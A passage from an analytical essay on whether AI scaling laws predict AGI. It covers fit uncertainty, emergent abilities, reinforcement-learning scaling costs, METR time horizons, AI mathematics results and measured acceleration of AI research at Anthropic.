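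Long extrapolations are much less reliable. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, fitted the Chinchilla formula to each of four published sets of training runs in the usual way. They then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well, and extended all the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between these curves by a factor of 14 in one set of runs and 146 in another. Some of this spread comes from poor fitting, which better software can fix. But in a synthetic example, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of about 75. A lab planning a run three times larger than its last can mostly ignore this uncertainty, but anyone forecasting the next decade has to account for it.

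### From loss to ability

A model's loss does not directly measure the abilities that customers pay for. It is an average over every token in a large body of text, and most of those tokens test spelling, grammar, common phrases or facts. A model could go from very poor to excellent at algebra with almost no effect on the average, because so little text contains algebra. Loss can also fall because a model has got better at predicting things that no customer wants.

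Loss is still a surprisingly good predictor of test scores when models are trained on the same data. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of very different sizes on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with equal loss got roughly equal scores on 12 tests, whether they had reached that loss through more parameters or more text. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review, describes later work in which this held even when models had different architectures or tokenizers (the software that splits text into tokens), provided the training data stayed the same.

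But labs do change their data, and predictions for single tasks are unreliable even when they don't. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On others, scores jumped, fell after first rising, got worse or followed no trend. Measuring the loss on computer code instead of web text could reverse which of two training datasets seemed better for a task.

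These results probably make prediction look harder than it is for a frontier lab. Some tasks show no trend because the models in the study cover too narrow a range of loss, as Lourie and colleagues found for one reading test. Forecasting methods have also improved since. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicts benchmark accuracy directly from training compute, rather than from loss. It fits a simple power law to the logarithm of accuracy when the ratio of tokens to parameters is fixed. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a neural network to forecast performance from the losses on individual tokens, and beats a standard formula by 44% on average across 66 tasks.

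It is easier to predict which of two options will do better. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an experiment with 25 training datasets in which very small models, using 0.01% of the target compute, could predict which of two datasets would do better more than 80% of the time on several well-known benchmarks. This is very useful to engineers choosing data, but investors can't learn from it what the finished model will be able to do.

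Average performance across many tasks changes more smoothly with scale than performance on single tasks, which supports the scaling claim if AGI means doing well on most things. It supports the claim less under a standard like the one Burnell and colleagues proposed at DeepMind, where a serious weakness in any one faculty counts against a system. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that instruction training can greatly change a model's scores without any change in pretraining compute, so two models at the same point on a scaling curve may differ a lot in use.

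### Emergent abilities

The jumps have caused the longest argument. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. By this definition, nobody can predict an emergent ability by extending the results of smaller models. The idea appealed to both optimists and people worried about safety, because it implied that the next model might suddenly have an ability that earlier models showed no sign of.

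*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. As a model's accuracy on each token climbs from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, its chance of a fully correct answer goes from 0.1% to 0.6%, 3%, 11% and 35%. On a chart, the final score stays near zero and then rises sharply, even though accuracy per token rises in a straight line.

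This explains some of the jumps, but not all of them. Du and colleagues found that scores on MMLU, on a set of school mathematics problems and on two similar Chinese tests stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb. They rescored the two exam-style tests using the probability the model gave to the right choice, which can rise gradually, and the threshold was still there. (The figure of 2.2 applies only to their data and tokenizer, so it can't be compared with the losses in the Chinchilla example.)

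Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside small models to see what happens when an ability appears suddenly. They used models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten copies of each size that differed only in their random starting values. On a task that involved continuing a repeated sequence, the copies that succeeded did so abruptly, but at different points in training. Some copies of the smaller models never learned the task, but all twenty copies at the two largest sizes did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

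The jump came when parts of the network called attention heads, which determine which earlier tokens affect a prediction, settled into useful patterns. When the researchers copied those patterns into a version saved just before the jump, most of the missing ability appeared at once. The jump therefore came from a real change inside the network rather than from how researchers scored the task. But the change happened partly by chance, and scale made it more likely. A forecast for such an ability should therefore give the probability that a model of a given size will have it. The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* likewise concludes that better metrics smooth out some jumps and leave others.

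Emergence doesn't clearly favour either side in the argument about AGI. It makes the failures of current models weak evidence about larger ones, but it also means a lab can't promise investors that a given budget will produce a particular ability.

### Small improvements and long tasks

Shrinking gains in loss can still be worth a lot of money. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from a simple model in which a task has many steps, the AI gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins everything. The longest task it completes with probability s is then

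H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With the required success rate for the whole task, s, set at 50%, an AI that gets 99% of steps right can complete tasks of about 69 steps. At 99.5% it can complete 138 steps, and at 99.9%, 693. Improving from 99% to 99.9% would add less than one point to its score on an ordinary test of single steps, but it makes the longest feasible task about ten times longer. If customers pay for long tasks, the model's value can grow quickly while its test scores barely change.

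Real models don't behave quite like this. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named words one at a time and asked for a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. But without room to reason before answering, the best model, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, with no sign of diminishing returns across the few sizes tested.

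One reason for the decline was that earlier mistakes led to later ones. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the earlier conversation, the models became less accurate on later steps. Making the models larger did not solve this, but letting them reason before answering did. Without written reasoning, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps in one turn, while its reasoning version, R1, completed more than 100. These results support the economic argument for spending more on AI, but they are poor evidence for the strong version of the scaling claim, since the largest gain came from a different kind of training and from longer answers. The formula also does not account for real agents' ability to notice and correct their mistakes.

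### Scaling reinforcement learning

The Chinchilla formula covers only pretraining, in which a model learns from every token. Reinforcement learning gives the model much less information per token. On a mathematics problem, for example, the model generates thousands of tokens of reasoning and then learns only whether its answer was right.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, ran the first large public study of how the gains grow with compute. It used more than 400,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's GB200 chips. Most of the experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and the team measured success on 1,000 similar problems that they had held back, with 16 attempts at each. They fitted this curve:

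R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after training with compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling that the success rate approaches, C_mid is the compute that delivers half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. This A and B are unrelated to Chinchilla's constants. If B is 1, reaching 90% of the gain takes nine times C_mid, and reaching 99% takes 99 times C_mid. The curve rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off.

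Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of their longest run and correctly predicted its course up to 100,000 hours. A much larger model also stayed close to its predicted curve from 16,000 to 45,000 hours. Patel was therefore slightly out of date when he told Amodei that reinforcement learning had no publicly known scaling law, although no lab had published such a curve for a frontier model.

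The ceiling applies to one model, one training recipe and one set of problems, and changing any of these can move it. Computing the network's last step at higher precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%, and a larger model also had a higher ceiling. Some recipes that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings, so a lab that chose its recipe from short runs could pick the wrong one. This evidence suggests that repeating the same training will bring diminishing returns, and a lab will respond by writing new problems or changing the recipe.

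Later experiments found that the ceiling is hard to locate in advance. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that runs of an affordable length gave little information about the ceiling, so the study fitted only the part of the curve before saturation. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a straight line, in which success rises with the logarithm of compute. Both fitted the measured range almost perfectly. Extrapolation worked well up to about twice the compute in mathematics, and less well in coding and planning. Amodei described the straight-line pattern to Patel. It can't continue forever on any fixed test, because a success rate can't exceed 100%.

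The pretraining trends reported in 2020 held over a factor of a million or more, whereas public predictions about reinforcement learning have succeeded over a factor of only two or three.

### Ord's calculation

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, compared the returns from more reinforcement learning with those from more inference compute, which lets a model reason for longer. He used charts of scores on a mathematics contest that OpenAI published with o1. Using 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to about 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to about 66%. Reinforcement learning therefore raised the score roughly half as much per tenfold increase, so matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

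Labs could afford early increases in reinforcement learning because they started from almost nothing. DeepSeek spent 3.75% as much compute on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an early version of its reasoning model, as on pretraining. For a lab starting at that level, ten times more reinforcement learning raises the total training bill by about a third, and a hundred times more makes it about 4.6 times as large. Ten thousand times more would cost 375 times as much as pretraining. Ord concludes that the rapid gains from scaling reinforcement learning can't last, and that most further progress from reasoning will have to come from longer answers, which add to the cost of every use.

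Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this, including that longer reasoning is often the cheaper way to improve results on problems a model can already sometimes solve. But it disputes the figure of 10,000. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, which contain few points, and o1 was a first attempt. Khatri's team found that the best recipe improved more than twice as fast with compute as a common older one, which suggests that the slope depends heavily on the method. Ord did check his estimate against comparisons between later OpenAI models and found them broadly consistent, so the direction of his result seems more reliable than the exact number.

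Epoch AI also replies that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls very roughly five to tenfold a year. In April 2025 an OpenAI model needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. By December another model needed about 5 million, and the cost had fallen to about a third. If costs kept falling tenfold a year, a task that costs $50,000 when AI first manages it might cost $500 two years later. Epoch admits that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small models trained on larger models' answers, and that such models tend to be more brittle.

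Ord and Epoch can both be right, because Ord is mostly concerned with the newest abilities and Epoch with existing ones. Epoch's point probably matters more to customers, since they can wait for prices to fall. A lab that sells itself as the leader has to keep paying for the newest abilities while they are still expensive, and it has perhaps a year or two to earn the money back before the same abilities become cheap everywhere.

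### Data, power, chips and money

The first limit is the supply of text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with 1 trillion parameters should train on 26.5 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion parameters on 292 trillion. The web collection that Aschenbrenner cited is close to the first figure in size, but only about a tenth of the second. Books, private documents and transcripts would add to the supply, and labs can repeat good text a few times (Chinchilla's training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times), but ordinary text seems unlikely to fill a gap that large.

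The usual reply is synthetic data, meaning text that models produce. Reinforcement learning is already a form of this, and it can reuse the same problem many times. Labs also train smaller models on the written reasoning of larger ones. Both methods still need checkable answers, which are scarce outside fields like mathematics and coding. A model that learns only from another model's answers also picks up that model's errors. Better data makes the supply last longer. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a study in which higher-quality text lowered the best ratio of tokens to parameters, so a lab could train a larger model on the same amount of text.

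Training the 10-trillion-parameter model would take about 1.75 × 10²⁸ calculations, which is 400 to 2,200 times the estimates for GPT-4. If compute for the largest runs keeps roughly tripling each year, a run of that size would come in about 2029. By a rough estimate, finishing it in 100 days would take about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips and 7 gigawatts, similar to the output of seven large nuclear reactors. This assumes that each H100, a 2022 chip that performs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at full speed, achieves 40% of that speed and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $24 billion.

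These numbers are probably too high, perhaps by several times, because newer chips do more with each watt, a longer run would need fewer of them, and many large models now use only some of their parameters for each token. Even so, one more step of this size seems within reach. Anthropic alone has committed about 37 times its estimated cost, although much of that money is for serving customers and for later years. Time may be a tighter limit than money, since some of Anthropic's reserved capacity won't start for years. A further hundredfold increase at the same prices would cost $2.4 trillion for a single model, which no company can pay.

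By the corrected Chinchilla formula, going from a 1-trillion-parameter model to a 10-trillion-parameter one takes 110 times the compute and lowers the loss from about 1.875 to 1.842. That improvement looks small if one counts only loss, and labs have good reason to put the money into other stages of training instead.

Improving efficiency is the other way around these limits. Chinchilla's gain over Gopher needed no extra chips, and changes to the network's design may bring larger gains. Baherwani and colleagues found that a different design, MLP-Mixer, learned the right pattern about ten times more efficiently than a transformer on one artificial task. That result proves little about chatbots, but it illustrates a limit of scaling laws. Their constants describe today's methods, so they can't be used to predict the curve for a better method.

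### Why the curves give no date for AGI

If a lab keeps the same training method, it can use a scaling law to predict how a quantity it has already measured will change in models somewhat larger than any it has trained. The lab can use these predictions to decide how big to make the next model, how much text to buy and which of two recipes to use for a full run. They also justify a good deal of spending, because they lower the risk that a very expensive training run will fail.

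Using scaling laws to predict when AGI will arrive requires knowing the loss, or the score on some test, at which a model becomes AGI, and no experiment has found such a point. The same methods would also have to apply up to that point, but the labs have already changed methods at least once. The prediction also requires knowing how fast compute will grow, which depends on investors.

Even if a particular loss were known to mean AGI, the curves studied by Mlodozeniec and Frei would give estimates that differ by a factor of 14 to 146 for the compute required to reach a target far beyond the data. If compute triples every year, the choice of fit alone would change the predicted date by two and a half to four and a half years.

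Sceptics can't use the scaling curves to predict when AGI will arrive either. The loss does show diminishing returns, but it would do so even if the next model reached AGI. Anyone who concludes from the flattening curve that AGI must be far off also assumes that loss measures ability.

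## Measured abilities and what produced the gains

Models' scores on direct tests of ability have risen very fast since 2023, but unevenly, and larger pretraining runs account for only part of the rise.

### How long a task a model can finish

The best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, 2025) proposed the measure because it was unclear what ordinary benchmark scores meant in practice. The tasks come mostly from software engineering and machine learning.

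METR pays people with the right skills to do the tasks and times them. According to a review of the method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, testers earned extra for speed or success, and they failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran past eight hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. Models then try the same tasks with no time limit, and METR fits a curve for each model:

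P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P is the chance that the model completes a task that takes people time t. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which that chance is 50%, and β sets how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the model reaches an 80% success rate only on tasks at most a quarter as long as its horizon, so a five-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can reliably do five-hour jobs.

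METR plots each leading model's time horizon against its release date and calculates the doubling time from the slope. All but the last of these estimates come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a January revision with 228 tasks. The last comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
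| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

METR's time horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019. Measured from 2023, the doubling time is 131 days, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161. This is roughly sevenfold growth a year, with a range of fivefold to elevenfold. Measured from 2024, the doubling time is 89 days, for which METR gives no interval. Some of the apparent speed-up comes from the choice of tasks. METR's previous set of 170 tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days for the period since 2023, and the new set lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for GPT-5.

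The time horizon estimates for the newest models are the least certain. METR had actual human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Opus 4.6 also failed too few tasks to show where its limit lies. Understanding AI reported that METR's David Rein publicly stressed how noisy the results are.

In a reanalysis titled *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped the assumption that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks of 2 minutes were almost as hard for models as tasks of 30 minutes, while difficulty rose fairly steadily outside that range. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The best models passed through the easier range in 2024 and early 2025, which may explain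 some of the very fast growth METR measured for those years. A second reanalysis, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), allowed for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic timing error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. So the growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon, unless METR's testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, which outsiders can't check without more data.

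METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer and more open-ended tasks. Exponential growth continued for some abilities, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models were weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding.

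### Mathematics

The steepest gains have come in mathematics. On Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath, the best score was about 5% in July 2025. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which Latent Space described as completely saturating the test.

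The evidence suggests that OpenAI's models did not get their scores on FrontierMath's Tier 4 by having seen the answers. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has the questions and solutions for 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems, but GPT-5.4 Pro solved only 25% of those, compared with 55% of the problems Epoch had kept back. Epoch did not find the difference statistically significant. Astra's score is too high for the result to depend on the shared problems.

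AI has also settled open questions in mathematics. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported. By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample was very quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. In November mathematicians used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) cites a version of the generalized hypothesis in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

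Memorized answers can't explain results like these. But the results come from an unusually favourable field, because software can check proofs, which helps both in training a model and in searching through its attempts. They are weaker evidence of what models can do in work where checking is slow or a matter of opinion.

### Where the same models do badly

Kelly's team at Google wanted to measure the lower limit of model performance, so they wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if some earlier model had got it wrong at least once, so the test is a deliberate collection of weak spots. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and the team gave every question to each of 18 models six times.

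The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The main score measures consistency by estimating the chance that a model answers all four variants of a question correctly four times each, or sixteen times in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this score, from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Small gaps between models on single tries became much larger on consistency, where Claude Opus 5.5 was 29.4 points behind Astra, compared with 6.6 points on single tries.

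If a model misses one variant once in its six attempts, the chance that four attempts drawn from those six are all correct is one in three. A single mistake in a family's 24 attempts therefore cuts the model's score for that family by two-thirds. Kelly and colleagues did not hold people to this standard. Individual testers answered one variant from each family and got 90.8% right. If their mistakes were random, they would have about a 68% chance of getting four variants right once each. The test therefore doesn't establish that the best models are less reliable than people, but it is relevant to automated work, where a company may run the same step thousands of times with nobody checking.

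Surprisingly, the models tended to do worse in categories where people did better, with a correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy across 19 categories. Visual perception errors, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects, accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. People found counting objects easy and were least accurate at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. In most families where a leading model failed at all, it failed on one variant and solved the other three every time, which suggests that the ability is incomplete rather than missing.

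In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI staff gave six recent models tasks from Epoch's own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against the employee standard and Astra 65%, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

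Epoch's test uses one small organization's tasks, graded by its own people. Still, models that benchmarks rank as equals scored 17 points apart on it, which is a reason to be cautious about benchmarks. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, and by that definition Epoch's test is more relevant than FrontierMath.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Two OpenAI releases in 2025 became test cases for the strong version of the scaling claim, in which size alone is enough.

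GPT-4.5 came out in February and was OpenAI's largest model to date. Andrej Karpathy, one of the company's founding researchers, said at the time that each half-step in the version number had meant roughly ten times more pretraining compute. GPT-4.5 also did not reason at length before answering, so it was close to a pure test of scaling up pretraining. OpenAI's launch figures compared it with the older GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small model trained by reinforcement learning to reason. On a mathematics contest, GPT-4o scored 9%, GPT-4.5 37% and o3-mini 87%. On the GPQA science questions, the scores were 54%, 71% and 80%, respectively.

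Much more pretraining had clearly helped, but the resulting model was very expensive and did worse than a small one wherever careful reasoning mattered. OpenAI withdrew it from its service for developers that July. These results didn't contradict the scaling laws, since the Chinchilla formula predicts only a small drop in loss from ten times the compute. But labs now had a better use for the money than more pretraining.

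Expectations for GPT-5, released in August, were much higher. Many people had waited more than two years for a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Gary Marcus wrote in the New York Times that the model had fallen short and showed decisively that gains from scaling had slowed. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said the idea of imminent AGI had been "effectively proven wrong".

Defenders replied that OpenAI had released GPT-4o, o1 and o3 between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so people had already got used to most of the improvement. METR's measurements support them. The time horizon doubled about six times in the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, or about once every five months. GPT-5's horizon was 1.8 times that of o3, released less than four months earlier, as the trend since 2023 would predict.

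OpenAI has not published how much pretraining GPT-5 had, so it is unclear whether GPT-5 was a test of scaling at all. Many defenders argue that the company built it to be cheap to run and didn't scale it up much. If so, Marcus can't conclude from its performance that bigger pretraining runs fail, though he could fairly say that OpenAI's decision to spend elsewhere shows what the company thought of the returns on such runs.

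Ryan Greenblatt had expected more progress in 2025 than occurred. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he says he had seen reasonable arguments that far more reinforcement learning, together with larger training runs, would bring very fast progress that year, perhaps an eight-hour time horizon by August. He counts GPT-5 among several runs much bigger than GPT-4, which conflicts with the defenders' account. Progress in 2025 was maybe 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps. Opus 4.6 probably reached the eight-hour horizon about six months after August. It was wrong to assume that a big increase in spending would produce a sudden leap, or that the absence of one meant progress was ending.

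### Separating the causes

A new model usually differs from the last one in several ways, so it is hard to tell from the total gain what caused it. Comparisons that hold most things constant are more informative.

GPT-4.5 is the best public example of gains from scaling up pretraining. The closest example for reinforcement learning is o1, which OpenAI made by further training the pretrained model behind GPT-4o. o1 scored at least 70% on GPQA, roughly what GPT-4.5 later achieved mainly through size. But o1 also uses more compute to answer each question, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of inference compute.

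Kelly and colleagues isolated the effect of inference compute by running the same trained models with different amounts of reasoning, and found that more reasoning helped a lot on some tasks and little on others. Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency score on mathematical and symbolic questions rose from 55.1% at low effort to 97.5% at high effort, but its score on vision questions rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. The smaller Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% overall with no reasoning and 44.7% with a lot of reasoning, and a small amount was enough for 78% of that gain. Some models benefited little from extra reasoning. GPT-6 Astra, for example, lost only 2.5 points at low effort.

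*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, a LessWrong post, puts Astra's time horizon at about 19 minutes when it must answer immediately in a single token, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. This estimate is very rough, since it was 150 minutes before the analysts added ten imaginary benchmarks of long tasks and assumed that Astra would fail them all. Even so, models that can reason and use tools had reached horizons of many hours by early 2026, so much of that length seems to come from reasoning and tools. The underlying network has probably improved as well. GPT-4 managed 3.5 minutes on METR's tasks, although the two sets of tasks are too different for a close comparison.

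Longer thinking can't fully explain the gains, because some newer models do better in less time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes simulations in which Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes.

The software around a model can greatly change its test score or barely affect it. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive reasoning, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and nearly 100% with a custom adapter (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). But when METR moved its tests from one general-purpose system to another, the time horizons of all five models it checked stayed within their earlier confidence intervals. Custom software for one test can apparently raise a score more than a new model generation does, which is a reason to be careful with headline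 scores.

These contributions can't simply be added up, because they aren't independent. Before 2023, reinforcement learning on reasoning hardly worked, because models erred so often at each step that they rarely reached a right answer for training to reward. Better pretrained models made it possible. Other changes arrive together. Latent Space calls GPT-6 Astra OpenAI's first "Stargate" model, after the company's large data-centre project, and describes it as "lightly looped", which presumably means that data passes through some of the network's layers more than once. If that is right, Astra's jump came from both more compute and a modified design, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

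The record fits the middle version of the scaling claim best. Labs kept the language model and got very large gains by scaling reinforcement learning, reasoning and tools on top of it. The record supports the strong version less well, because the clearest test of pretraining alone brought a real but modest improvement at a high price. It is less clear how long the gains from reinforcement learning, reasoning and tools can continue. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* links the faster growth to the rapid increase in reinforcement learning and expects a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute. At Anthropic, at least, no slowdown was visible by October 2026, and the likely reason is relevant to the weak version of the claim.

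### AI that speeds up AI research

The weak version of the claim requires only that models be good enough at AI research to help invent whatever is missing. The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

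METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's benchmark index. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was more confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

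If AI's help roughly doubled overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that speed-up at roughly tenfold. (She works at METR but did not work on the assessment.) Her calculation assumes that compute and better algorithms normally contribute equally to progress, so if progress doubles while compute grows as before, the algorithms' contribution has to triple. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If those two matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows a range of four to nine, then settles on roughly ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff had informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

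The match is less impressive than it looks because the answer depends heavily on the assumptions. For example, if labour counted for 70% and experiments for 30%, tripling output would take less than five times the labour. Staff estimates of their own productivity are also weak evidence.

A bigger problem is that outsiders can't check the central judgement. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic had been cautious in public, saying in August that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration,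 but an eleven-week search can't prove that none exists.

The speed-up was also measured on well-specified tasks, which don't include choosing what to work on. In METR's November update, its researchers scored new AI evaluations that models had designed and found none of them useful. Newsroom America reports that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. If models keep getting faster at writing code and running experiments but no better at choosing what to work on, researchers' judgement will increasingly limit the pace of research.

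Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared OpenAI's and Google's published results on real internal work with the horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of that gap comes from the tasks, since METR's are self-contained and automatically scored, while a lab's own work depends on colleagues, old code and unclear goals. A short horizon on messy work doesn't rule out a twofold speed-up, because a model that handles hundreds of one-hour jobs can save a researcher a great deal of time. The researcher still has to split up the work and check the results.

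## Arguments that current methods lack something essential

Most critics of the scaling claim accept that the models have improved a great deal, but disagree with the labs about where the improvement leads. People often confuse three of their conclusions. Some critics think scaling will stop giving gains, others think the gains will continue without ever amounting to AGI, and still others think today's labs will build AGI, but by a method they haven't found yet. An investor who expects the gains to stop should probably sell. One who expects steady gains without AGI might hold the shares because of the prospect of better office software, and one who expects these labs to find the missing method has a reason to buy.

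The view that current methods lack something essential is easily confused with the view that scaling no longer helps. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and formerly its chief scientist, said in a November 2025 interview that what the labs were doing would "go some distance and then peter out" (Patel, *Ilya Sutskever*). Many people took this to mean that scaling was over. He then clarified on X that scaling would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

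### Poor generalisation

Sutskever divides the recent history of AI into an age of research, from 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025. Companies loved pretraining because more data and compute reliably gave a better model, which made it a low-risk investment, while research guarantees no such improvement. He thought another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform everything, so the field was back in an age of research, "just with big computers".

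Sutskever argues that models generalise much worse than people, so what they learn on one task carries over poorly to others. He compares a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique with one who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Models resemble the first, because labs collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more. Sutskever suspects that labs also choose reinforcement learning tasks with the benchmarks they will publish in mind. Poor generalisation and this choice of tasks would together explain why models did so well on tests and yet, when asked to fix a bug, could introduce a second one and then bring back the first.

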